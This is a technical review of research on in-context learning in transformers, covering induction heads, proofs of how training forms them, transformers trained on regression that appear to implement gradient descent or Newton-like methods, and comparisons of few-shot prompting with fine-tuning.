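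"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads by behavior, because the researchers had no good way to analyze the weights of models with feed-forward blocks. One test, for prefix matching, repeats 25 random tokens four times and measures how much of a head's attention goes to the tokens that followed the current token in earlier repetitions. Another measures whether a head makes the tokens it attends to more probable. A head that does both counts as an induction head, whatever circuit it uses.

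Olsson and colleagues first argue that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, and stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. The paper places this rise between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, but also gives a range of 1 to 3 billion for the small models. Large models were then 1 or 2% of the way through training. One-layer models developed no induction heads, and their loss fell little along a text.

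The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the loss averaged over all tokens. Before the change, loss largely stopped falling at around the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it kept falling beyond that point.

The model's errors also changed during the bump, as Olsson and colleagues showed with the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The model became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter". An induction head should cause this mistake, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". The passage is only an illustration, but a general improvement in language would not explain why this prediction got worse.

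The timing alone does not show that induction heads cause the rise in the score. Olsson and colleagues point out that both could have a common cause. The model might be learning at this stage to use the output of one layer in the next, which would allow induction heads to form along with other mechanisms that need several layers. The bump would look the same even if those other mechanisms caused much of the rise.

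The evidence is also less precise for large models. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 copies of each small model during training but only 14 or 15 of each large one, so two changes in a large model could seem simultaneous because no copy was saved between them. Each model was trained only once, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same texts in the same order, but the same pattern appeared in small models trained only on books. Olsson and colleagues also checked whether scheduled changes in the training settings might explain the bump. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, but they do not think it caused the change.

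### Giving a single layer the missing information

The next argument comes from changing the design of the network. If induction heads produce the rise, a one-layer model should show it too once a single head can do the matching. Olsson and colleagues therefore let each head mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

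Here $k_j$ is the original key at position $j$, and $k'_j$ is the new one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head. They call this a "smeared key". In the example, the key at "Petrova" would now contain part of the key for "Nurse", the information that the previous-token head provided.

With smeared keys, the one-layer model went through the sudden change that ordinary one-layer models do not show, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because the researchers changed the models and the score changed as predicted.

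The smeared-key experiment does not establish that the heads used the extra information only for induction. Smeared keys give a head information about which tokens are adjacent, and this could improve predictions in other ways. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, but warn that larger models may have additional mechanisms.

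### Removing the heads

Olsson and colleagues consider ablation their strongest evidence. They removed the heads of the small models one at a time and measured the effect on the score. For each test, they first ran the intact model and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero and forced the other heads to attend to the same places as before.

This procedure measures what a head contributes to later content but not how it affects where later heads attend. It therefore misses the main contribution of a previous-token head, which is to help the induction head attend to the right position. It works better for induction heads because they mostly copy content toward the output.

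In the small models without feed-forward blocks, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. The score has few other possible sources in these models, because only attention heads can bring in information about earlier tokens, and their effects on the prediction are nearly additive. Olsson and colleagues reported no evidence that the models were running an optimization algorithm inside their layers, which other researchers had speculated might explain in-context learning.

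The results are harder to interpret for models with feed-forward blocks. Setting a head's output to zero may itself disrupt a later block. Or two heads may each provide the information a block needs, so removing either one has little effect. In one exception, removing one of the induction heads from the six-layer model with feed-forward blocks changed the score in the opposite direction, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain why.

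Removing most heads that were *not* induction heads increased the score, which shows that a higher score does not always mean a model uses its context better. Suppose a model can predict a word either from general knowledge or from an earlier occurrence in the text. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, early predictions get worse, while later ones can still rely on the earlier occurrence. The gap between early and late predictions widens, which raises the score, although the model has become worse overall.

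Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models because of the compute required, which grows faster than model size since larger models also have more heads to ablate. Other researchers have since run such ablations on larger pretrained models.

### Heads that match more than identical tokens

An exact copying rule cannot explain how a model translates a sentence or classifies a new review, because the right answer may not have appeared after identical text earlier. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models follow a looser rule, in which they find earlier text *similar* to the current text and predict something similar to what followed it. Their fourth argument is based on three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. The copying scores in the table can range from −1 to 1, and the matching scores are average attention values.

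| What the head does | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier text | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Helps to translate | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches a pattern | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The researchers gave the translation head a sentence in English, French and German. As the model processed the later versions, the head attended to the earlier words whose translations came next, skipping back and forth where the word order differed. It did not always raise the probability of the right word directly, perhaps because later layers had to process its output first. The definition requires a head to copy random tokens, and this head's copying score is low, so it fits the definition less well than the other heads do.

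They tested the pattern-matching head on an invented classification task. Each line contained two words and a number: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a color and an animal, and 3 for a color and a fruit. A line might read "June lion: 0". When the model had to supply the number, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. It often ignored lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to a different type.

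The example is a few-shot prompt, so it connects the fall of loss with learning from demonstrations. It shows that the same head can copy random tokens and help to classify new combinations. But Olsson and colleagues chose the heads because their behavior was interesting, and tested them on only a few tasks. They treat the examples as evidence that induction heads could plausibly account for much of in-context learning, not as an estimate of how much.

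Two further arguments rely on reasoning more than on new measurements. The first is that an induction head must help with later predictions because it finds earlier examples and copies what followed, and a longer text gives it more examples. Olsson and colleagues compare this to a nearest-neighbor algorithm, which predicts an outcome from the most similar earlier cases. The second is that they see no serious alternative explanation for in-context learning in two-layer models without feed-forward blocks. Ordinary copying heads are an unlikely explanation, since one-layer models also have them but show little in-context learning. These arguments support the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but they don't measure how much the heads contribute in larger models.

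The last argument is that small and large models look alike. Both show the same bump, similar scores before and after it, and induction heads that form at about the same time. If a different mechanism took over in large models, one might expect these measurements to show it. However, a large model has more heads and could form other circuits that combine several of them. If all such circuits form during the bump, they could together contribute more than the induction heads, and large models would still look like small ones.

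### How strong the case is

Olsson and colleagues graded each argument separately for the claim that induction heads contribute *something* and the claim that they produce *most* of in-context learning. Their grades for the stronger claim were:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appear at the same time | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Change in the network's design | Medium | Medium | Weak |
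| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
| Heads that translate and match patterns | None | None | Plausible |
| Known mechanism | Weak | None | None |
| Resemblance of small and large models | None | None | By analogy |
| Overall | Strong | Medium | Medium |

The overall grade of "medium" for large models rests on correlations. The known mechanism and the ablations more firmly support the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence for this claim as strong in both kinds of small model and medium in large ones. They also think the case is stronger at the time of the sudden change than at the end of training, because other mechanisms might develop in between.

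Some earlier results seemed to conflict with Olsson and colleagues' account. O'Connor and Andreas had found in 2021 that removing all words except nouns from the context could lower the loss, though an induction head depends on which words follow which. This happened only when they retrained the model on the altered text, and the differences were small. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with hidden Markov models, an LSTM did better than transformers, whereas LSTMs fall behind transformers on later tokens in real text. Olsson and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues, suspect that the invented data suited LSTMs better. That is plausible, but if so, an explanation of in-context learning on one kind of data may not apply to the other.

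### A score that stays constant

After the sudden change, the score stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it was about the same in a two-layer model as in the one with 13 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy suggests that large models are better than tiny ones at learning from context, but the score, taken literally, would mean that they are no better. Olsson and colleagues found this strange. They compared other positions, including the last of the 8,192 tokens in the window, and still found only slight differences between models.

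Large models predict tokens better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, the loss falls by about the same amount in models of all sizes. One possible reason is that larger models have learned more about the world and so need less text to identify the kind of document.

The constant score is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that larger models have larger exponents. Suppose that a small model's loss falls from 3.4 nats at the 50th token to 3.0 at the 500th, and a large model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0. Both have a score of 0.4, but the small model's loss has fallen by 12% and the large model's by 17%, which correspond to exponents of about 0.05 and 0.08. The large model thus seems better at using its context when the losses are compared by ratio rather than by difference.

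The same 0.4 nats may also be harder to gain from a lower starting point. A model that already predicts the easy words at position 50 can improve only on harder ones. Loss at the 50th token continues to fall after the sudden change, so the model may need new mechanisms to keep its score constant. A constant score is therefore weak evidence that induction heads remain the main mechanism until the end of training. Olsson and colleagues have no explanation for why the growing ability and the growing difficulty balance so exactly.

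### How training builds an induction head

The previous-token head and the induction head are of little use without each other, and observing when induction heads appear does not explain how gradient descent produces them. Theorists had several results on this question by 2025, which Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) review in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Reddy had described an induction head in 2023 using only three adjustable numbers, and Bietti and colleagues had shown that one can form after three steps of gradient descent. Several of the proofs covered only networks trained in prescribed stages, however, so Muşat and colleagues asked what happens when all the weights change together.

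In one simple task, a model gets $N$ item-label pairs, followed by one of the items again, and has to give that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors, drawn anew each time, so the weights cannot store the answers. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and an output layer. If the vectors have $D$ entries, it has $28D^2$ weights, or 280,000 for $D = 100$.

Muşat and colleagues proved that training can vary these weights in only 19 independent ways, regardless of $D$ and $N$. Their proof uses the fact that rotating or reflecting all the item vectors in the same way leaves the data statistically unchanged, so it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. The only square matrices that stay the same under every rotation and reflection are multiples of the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each block of the gradient must therefore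 be such a multiple or zero. Blocks that deal with positions can also include a second fixed matrix, which links an item's position to its label's.

If all the weights start at zero, they already have this form, and every training step preserves it, changing only the multipliers. There are 3 multipliers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. The proof assumes that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, but the weights also had the predicted structure in experiments with ordinary random samples.

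In these experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, as the previous-token head does. The second makes the final item attend to the label that retrieved the same item, which is the matching step of the induction head. The third passes that label to the output. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, training went almost the same way but was slightly faster.

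Muşat and colleagues also proved the order in which the three numbers first exceed one half. The proof further assumes that the input vectors are at right angles to each other and that the question is always about the last pair. The number for the output passes one half first, then the one for the matching step, and then the one for the previous-token step, so the circuit forms from back to front.

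This order makes sense because an untrained attention head averages everything it can attend to. The right label makes up a share of the average proportional to $1/N$, so passing the average on lowers the loss a little. The output step therefore emerges after a time proportional to $N$. Attending to the right label then lowers the loss further, so the second layer starts to improve. It can improve even before a proper previous-token head forms, because the first layer's average at each label already contains a faint trace of the item before it. That trace also shrinks as the context grows, and the matching step takes a time proportional to $N^2$. After that, the gradient for the previous-token step is strong and the rest of the circuit forms quickly.

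This explains the long wait followed by a sudden improvement in a task where no other solution works. Muşat and colleagues say that in-context learning has emerged when all three numbers have passed one half, so by their definition it cannot exist without an induction head. Their proof explains how training can produce the circuit, but it is not evidence of how much the circuit contributes to the fall in loss on real text. Many other abilities also lower the loss on real text while an induction head is forming, and large models have feed-forward blocks and many more heads.

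For long contexts, the total time to complete the circuit grows as $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes training take about four times as long. Muşat and colleagues confirmed this experimentally. It also fits an observation by Tom Lieberum, a student who had commented on Olsson and colleagues' paper. He noted that a model easily learns induction from invented data with a context of only four tokens. Muşat and colleagues suggest that placing related items close together in a text could, like shortening the context, help induction heads form sooner.

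## Gradient descent inside transformers trained on regression

An induction head works when the right answer, or something close to it, already appears in the prompt. If a prompt contains the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and then the input 3, the answer, 6, is not in the prompt, so the model has to calculate it. To find out how a transformer might do this, several groups trained small transformers only on numerical problems. Their leading hypothesis was that the network fits a function to the examples by gradient descent, without changing its own weights.

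### Learning a class of functions

Brown and colleagues had left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognizes one it had already learned in training. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied a narrower version of this question in which they controlled all the training data.

In their version, a prompt is a list of pairs $(x_1, f(x_1)), \dots, (x_k, f(x_k))$ followed by a new input $x_q$. The function $f$ is a random member of some class, such as the linear functions. A model learns this class in context, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if

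$$\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\ell\bigl(M(P),\,f(x_q)\bigr)\bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $M(P)$ is the model's answer to the prompt $P$, and $\ell$ is a measure of error such as the squared difference. The average is over random functions and random inputs. The definition concerns only the answers, not how the model produces them. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) adopts this framework and notes that ordinary least squares, the textbook method of fitting a linear function to data, also counts as an in-context learner.

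The main class was the linear functions $f(x)=w\cdot x$, where each output is a weighted sum of 20 input numbers. The model has to work out the coefficients in $w$ from the examples. Inputs and coefficients came from a normal distribution. The model had GPT-2's design, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, but received vectors of numbers instead of text. It started from random weights and trained on 32 million prompts, each with a new function.

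Least squares recovers all 20 coefficients exactly from 20 examples. Garg and colleagues scaled the squared error so that always answering zero scores 1. On this scale, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. With fewer than 20 examples, many linear functions fit the data, and least squares picks the one with the smallest coefficients. The transformer's error was close to that of least squares in this range too.

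Memorization cannot explain these results. If the network had used the best of the 32 million sets of coefficients from its training, its error would have been about 0.2. It also did not rely on finding an example similar to the new input. When all the examples came from one region of the input space and the new input from another, its error after 40 examples was only 0.004.

Garg and colleagues also trained a separate network for each of three harder classes:

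| Class of functions | Examples | Transformer's error | Error of another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with only 3 of the 20 coefficients not zero | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso, which favors zero coefficients) |
| Decision trees with four levels of questions | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost, a standard method for trees) |
| Two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network of the same kind, trained on the examples) |

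The comparison on decision trees favors the transformer, which was trained on trees of exactly this kind, while XGBoost is a general-purpose method. These trees depend only on the sign of each input number. When XGBoost received just the signs, its error fell to 0.31, still much higher than the transformer's. The network trained on the third class could also learn linear functions from a prompt, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples, although it had not been trained on them specifically.

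These experiments leave out much of what Brown and colleagues described. The prompts contain no language and no instructions. The network is trained on the same kind of problem that it later has to solve, like the recurrent networks of Younger and colleagues in 2001, so its ability is not a by-product of predicting text. The task is always to predict the value of a linear function, so the network only has to find the coefficients, not recognize which of several familiar tasks it has been given. Without examples, its best answer is always zero, so a zero-shot prompt would test nothing.

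Researchers who train transformers on regression know the best possible answer to every prompt and can compare the network's answer with it. Garg and colleagues called learning from input-output pairs the standard notion of in-context learning and contrasted it with Olsson and colleagues' more general one. They left open to what extent large language models learn this way.

### One attention head can take a gradient step

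A close match with least squares does not show how the network arrives at its answers. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed a mechanism and showed that a single attention head can carry it out. Suppose that a prompt contains $N$ pairs. Fitting a linear function to them by gradient descent means reducing the average squared error

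$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$$

The gradient of this error is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$. If all the coefficients start at zero, the gradient is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step of size $\eta$ in the opposite direction gives

$$w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i x_i$$

and the prediction for the new input is therefore

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

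An attention head can compute this sum. Its query is the new input $x_q$, and each example supplies its input $x_i$ as the key and its output $y_i$ as the value, so the matching score is $x_i\cdot x_q$. The head multiplies each value by its score and adds the results, and its output weights scale the total by $\eta/N$, which gives the prediction without explicitly computing the coefficients.

The construction differs from an ordinary transformer in two ways. It uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so the scores can be negative and need not add up to 1. It also requires each vector to contain both an input and its output, which occupy different positions in most prompts.

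Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule $y=2x$, with a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4. The prediction is

$$\hat y=\frac{0.4}{2}\,(2\cdot1\cdot3+4\cdot2\cdot3)=0.2\cdot30=6$$

which is correct, because the step has moved the coefficient from 0 to exactly 2. Now double the inputs, so that the pairs are (2, 4) and (4, 8). The rule is still $y=2x$ and the right answer is still 6, but with the same step size the prediction is

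$$\hat y=\frac{0.4}{2}\,(4\cdot2\cdot3+8\cdot4\cdot3)=0.2\cdot120=24$$

The step has moved the coefficient to 8. Doubling the inputs made the gradient four times as large, so a step size that was right for the smaller inputs now overshoots. A second step of the same size would take the coefficient to −16. A step size of 0.1 would have given the right answer, but the step size is part of the head's weights and doesn't adjust to the prompt. Least squares would answer 6 in both cases, so rescaling the inputs is one way to tell it apart from gradient descent with a fixed step size.

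Garg and colleagues had tested their 12-layer network on larger inputs and coefficients. After 40 examples, its error rose from 0.0006 to 0.043 when they doubled the inputs and to 0.58 when they tripled them. Tripling the coefficients instead raised it only to 0.028. Gradient descent tuned to the original range of inputs would show a similar pattern. It would fail on larger inputs, but with larger coefficients its predictions would grow in proportion to the outputs and stay equally accurate in relative terms. But many other methods tuned to a particular range of inputs would also fail outside it.

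### Whether trained networks use it

The derivation proves that a transformer *can* perform gradient descent, but not that training produces weights that do so, or that a larger trained network gets its answers this way.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) extended the first claim to transformers with softmax and feed-forward blocks. They proved that a fixed number of layers can take a gradient step on one example, and that stacking more layers allows more steps. They also proved that a transformer can solve ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large coefficients, by updating the exact solution one example at a time. Each update also takes a fixed number of layers, but the construction needs much longer vectors. Since a transformer could use either method, the proofs do not show which one it learns.

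The best evidence that training finds gradient descent comes from the simplest network, a single linear attention layer. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one on regression problems with ten-dimensional inputs and ten examples per prompt. Its weights closely matched those constructed to perform gradient descent, after a correction for scale. The correction was needed because multiplying the values by a number and dividing the scores by it leaves the output unchanged. The group then averaged the two sets of weights, and the resulting layer had the same loss as both originals, which would be surprising if the trained layer worked differently.

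When the range of the inputs changed, the trained layer's error rose by the same amount as that of gradient descent with a step size tuned for the old range. The layer had been trained for a single use, but when it was applied repeatedly, both it and gradient descent kept lowering the loss at the same rate for 50 steps, provided the steps were made smaller.

In this network, the evidence for the second claim largely settles the third as well, since a single linear layer has no other parts that could produce the answer. The third claim is less clear for ordinary transformers. A layer with one softmax head could not match gradient descent, but two heads came closer. Von Oswald and colleagues explained that for small scores $s$, $e^s$ is roughly $1+s$, and a second head can cancel the unwanted 1. The trained weights of the two heads showed such a cancellation. Adding layer normalization, a standard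 component that rescales the vectors, also made the match worse.

Von Oswald and colleagues then put inputs and outputs at separate positions, as in an ordinary prompt. With this format, a two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Shortly before the network's loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position came to depend strongly on the neighboring position. The researchers take this to mean that the first layer joins each input to its output and the second takes the gradient step. The two layers work together similarly to a previous-token head and an induction head, except that the second layer adds up contributions from all the examples.

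Akyürek and colleagues studied deeper networks with softmax and feed-forward blocks, and compared the networks' predictions with those of standard methods. The inputs had eight dimensions, and the researchers paid special attention to prompts with fewer than eight examples. With eight or more noiseless examples, only one linear function fits, so any method that fits the data exactly gives the same predictions.

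One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though still not close to it. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. This is evidence against the deeper networks performing a single gradient step, but they could still be performing many, because gradient descent from zero also converges to the least-squares solution.

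When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the outputs, their network's answers were closest to those of ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty for that amount of noise. A network could therefore give Bayesian answers by running an ordinary regression algorithm, so Xie and colleagues' Bayesian theory and the gradient-descent account could both be correct.

To look for the algorithm itself, they trained probes, small separate networks that predict a given quantity from the activations. They probed for the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which appears in the gradient step above, and for the least-squares coefficients. The probes could recover the sum by about layer 7 and the coefficients by about layer 12, the order in which a regression algorithm would calculate them. The probes recovered the sum much less well from a control network that was always trained with the same coefficients and so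 didn't need to infer them from its prompt.

Akyürek and colleagues call the probing evidence preliminary. Ridge regression also uses the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$, so finding it does not favor gradient descent over ridge regression. The network stored both quantities the probes looked for in a more complicated form than the constructions do. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, an experimenter would have to change the stored quantity and check that the answer changes accordingly.

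### Faster algorithms

Von Oswald and colleagues found that deeper networks with $K$ layers generally outperformed $K$ steps of plain gradient descent, even with only linear attention. Plain gradient descent has trouble when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as they usually do. A step size small enough for the direction with the most variation makes progress very slow along the direction with the least.

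The trained networks were a good match for a variant of gradient descent called GD++, which also changes the inputs at every step to make the strengths of their directions more equal. It turns a direction of strength $\lambda$ into one of strength $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. With $\gamma=0.1$, strengths of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.8. Matching a five-layer network required tuning $\gamma$ and the step size separately for each layer. The predictions then matched almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer preserved the loss. The evidence about the mechanism is therefore weaker than for a single layer.

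Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out mathematically which weights are best. For one linear attention layer, they proved that the best possible weights carry out a step of preconditioned gradient descent,

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-A\,\nabla L(w_k)$$

where the matrix $A$ in effect gives each direction its own step size. Steps are larger in directions where the inputs vary little. They are also more cautious when there are few examples. If the inputs have variance 1 in all $d$ directions, the best step size with $n$ examples is $n/(n+d+1)$. In 20 dimensions, this is 0.49 for 20 examples and 0.90 for 200. A small step makes sense with few examples because they give only a rough estimate of the right direction.

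The matrix $A$ is fitted to the training problems and then stays fixed, so it does not solve the problem of the doubled inputs. Ahn and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues independently found the same best weights and proved that training reaches them. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues showed only that some weights that carry out several preconditioned steps are critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Training could settle there, but better weights might exist elsewhere. In experiments with three layers, the trained weights had the predicted structure, and the loss at these critical points was close to zero.

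Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued for a different algorithm. With inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and outputs in a vector $y$, the least-squares coefficients are $S^{-1}X^{T}y$, where $S=X^{T}X$. The hard part is the inverse of $S$. The iterative Newton method improves an estimate $M$ of this inverse by repeating

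$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_k S M_k$$

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S$ is $1^2+2^2=5$ and $X^{T}y$ is $1\cdot2+2\cdot4=10$, so the correct coefficient is 2. If the first estimate of the inverse of $S$ is 0.1, the first coefficient is 1. The table compares Newton's method from this starting point with gradient descent from the same point, using a step size for gradient descent that halves the error each time.

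| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Newton's method squares the relative error at every step, so the number of gradient descent steps needed to match it grows exponentially with the number of Newton steps. In one dimension, a better step size would remove this advantage, but in many dimensions no single step size suits directions of very different strengths.

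To track a transformer's calculation, Fu and colleagues trained a separate output step for each layer that converted the layer's activations into a prediction. The predictions improved from layer to layer at a rate similar to Newton's method, with each middle layer making about as much progress as three Newton steps. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The transformer also converged almost as quickly when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. An LSTM's predictions did not improve across its layers.

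This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in such networks. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method, because Fu and colleagues compared predictions rather than weights. They proved that a transformer can take one Newton step per layer, but their trained network made about three steps' worth of progress per layer, so it does not follow their construction exactly.

The two kinds of algorithm also overlap. Von Oswald and colleagues had noted that the change GD++ makes to the inputs resembles the first terms of a series for the inverse matrix. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation of why transformers perform similarly to Newton's method on linear data. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a variant of gradient descent can approximate the inverse implicitly and converge at a similar rate, and they take this as support for their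 own claim. Fast convergence therefore rules out the simple version of the gradient-descent account but not every version.

### What depth and feed-forward blocks contribute

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a feed-forward block can help a transformer fit curved functions by turning each input into more useful features. The attention layer can then take a gradient step on a linear function of those features. On sine waves, this network behaved much like a conventional network after one gradient step on its last layer.

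*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) reviews two similar findings. Sun and colleagues showed that feed-forward blocks can compute polynomial features for nonlinear regression. Bordelon and colleagues found that additional layers help when the spread of the inputs differs from prompt to prompt, because no fixed matrix $A$ then suits every prompt and several plain gradient steps do better than a single step.

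Raj and Reddy add a reason for depth unrelated to taking more gradient steps. They limit the total information the examples can pass on and compare passing it on all at once with passing it on over several layers. Several layers help only if the information obtained in one layer changes what the next layer should extract.

When the coefficients are normally distributed, as in most of the experiments above, a measurement reduces the uncertainty about them by the same amount whatever its result. A network's measurements can therefore all be fixed in advance, so one layer without feed-forward blocks does as well as any deeper network with the same limit.

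The situation changes if the coefficients are arranged in a tree. In Raj and Reddy's example, the tree is binary, with one coefficient at each branching point, and only the coefficients along a single path from the root to a leaf are nonzero. A tree with four levels of branching has 15 coefficients, four of them nonzero. Measuring the coefficient at the root shows which branch to follow, so a four-layer network can measure only the coefficients on the right path, one per layer. In a one-layer network, the choice of measurements has to be fixed before any result shows the path.

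In this theory, each feed-forward block uses the results so far to select what the next attention layer collects, and the last block computes the answer from the collected information. Raj and Reddy trained linear-attention networks that matched the theory's quantitative predictions. Their interventions on the attention keys confirmed that the summaries formed in intermediate layers control which information later layers exchange. This is more direct evidence of a mechanism than probing provides, but the network and task were designed to fit the theory.

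Raj and Reddy's calculation shows that one layer is enough for normally distributed coefficients, but Fu and colleagues' transformer kept improving over many layers on such problems. The difference probably comes from the number of examples. Raj and Reddy assume infinitely many examples, with inputs that vary equally in all directions. The sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ is then proportional to the coefficients, apart from noise, so there is no matrix to invert. With a few dozen examples, the inputs vary unequally across directions by chance, and a network needs further steps to correct for this.

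## Tests of the gradient-descent account on pretrained language models

The regression experiments give evidence of gradient descent only in small transformers trained on regression problems. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, looked for it in pretrained language models and argued that few-shot prompting is a form of implicit fine-tuning.

### Attention rewritten as a weight update

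Like von Oswald and colleagues, they began with linear attention. Suppose that the tokens of the demonstrations have keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, and that $q$ is the query vector at the current position. The head's output is then

$$W_{\text{zero}}\,q+\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)=\Bigl(W_{\text{zero}}+\sum_i v_i k_i^{T}\Bigr)q$$

where $W_{\text{zero}}\,q$ is what the head would output without demonstrations. The two sides differ only in their brackets. With single numbers, a token with value 3 and key 2 adds 3 × (2 × 5) to the output for a query of 5. That equals (3 × 2) × 5, so the token has the same effect as adding 6 to a weight.

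Gradient descent similarly adds $\sum_i e_i x_i^{T}$ to a linear layer's weights, where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and each error signal $e_i$ indicates how the output for $x_i$ should change. Dai and colleagues therefore compare the keys to training inputs and the values to error signals, and call the values "meta-gradients". They acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complicated way.

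The analogy is also loose because the derivation allows any value vectors, including ones that don't behave like an error signal. An error signal depends on how wrong the current answer is, and shrinks toward zero as the answer improves.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested two publicly available GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. They either put up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations, in the same order, with one step for each. The fine-tuning changed only the matrices that compute keys and values. These are the average accuracies over the six datasets:

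| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 55.4% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 54.4% | 67.5% | 76.5% |

Prompting raised accuracy roughly twice as much as fine-tuning did. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the demonstrations. For each dataset, they tried seven random seeds and kept the set that worked best in the prompt. They also tuned the learning rate for fine-tuning.

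They then used four measures to compare what prompting and fine-tuning did to the model. The values in brackets are for the comparison in the second column.

| Measure | Comparison | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the questions corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrected | None | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Cosine between the two changes in attention output | Random change | 0.186 (0.002) | 0.225 (−0.001) |
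| Cosine between attention scores within the query text | Model before fine-tuning | 0.442 (0.338) | 0.434 (0.355) |
| Rank correlation of attention to the demonstration tokens | Random attention | 0.193 (0.000) | 0.214 (0.000) |

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Dai and colleagues took the results as strong evidence that the two procedures behave alike.

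The first measure is weaker evidence than it looks, because few-shot prompting answered about 76% of all questions correctly, and the questions that a little fine-tuning can correct are presumably easier than average. On one set of movie reviews, the smaller model with few-shot prompts correctly answered 91.8% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected and 92.7% of all questions.

The cosines of 0.186 and 0.225 correspond to angles of 79 and 77 degrees, so the changes are more alike than random ones would be, but far from identical. Random changes are also a weak baseline, because any two changes that improve a model's answers to the same questions will probably have something in common, whether or not gradient descent produced both.

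Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which adds a decaying average of earlier gradients to each step. By analogy, Dai and colleagues added a decaying sum of earlier value vectors to the output of attention. They trained two models with 350 million parameters, one with this change and one without. The change raised average few-shot accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%, which they count as further support for the gradient-descent account. But they note that it also makes attention favor recent tokens, which other researchers had already found helpful in language models, so gradient descent isn't needed to explain the improvement.

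### The same similarity without training

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the cosine similarity for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to length 1 before subtracting the zero-shot output, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

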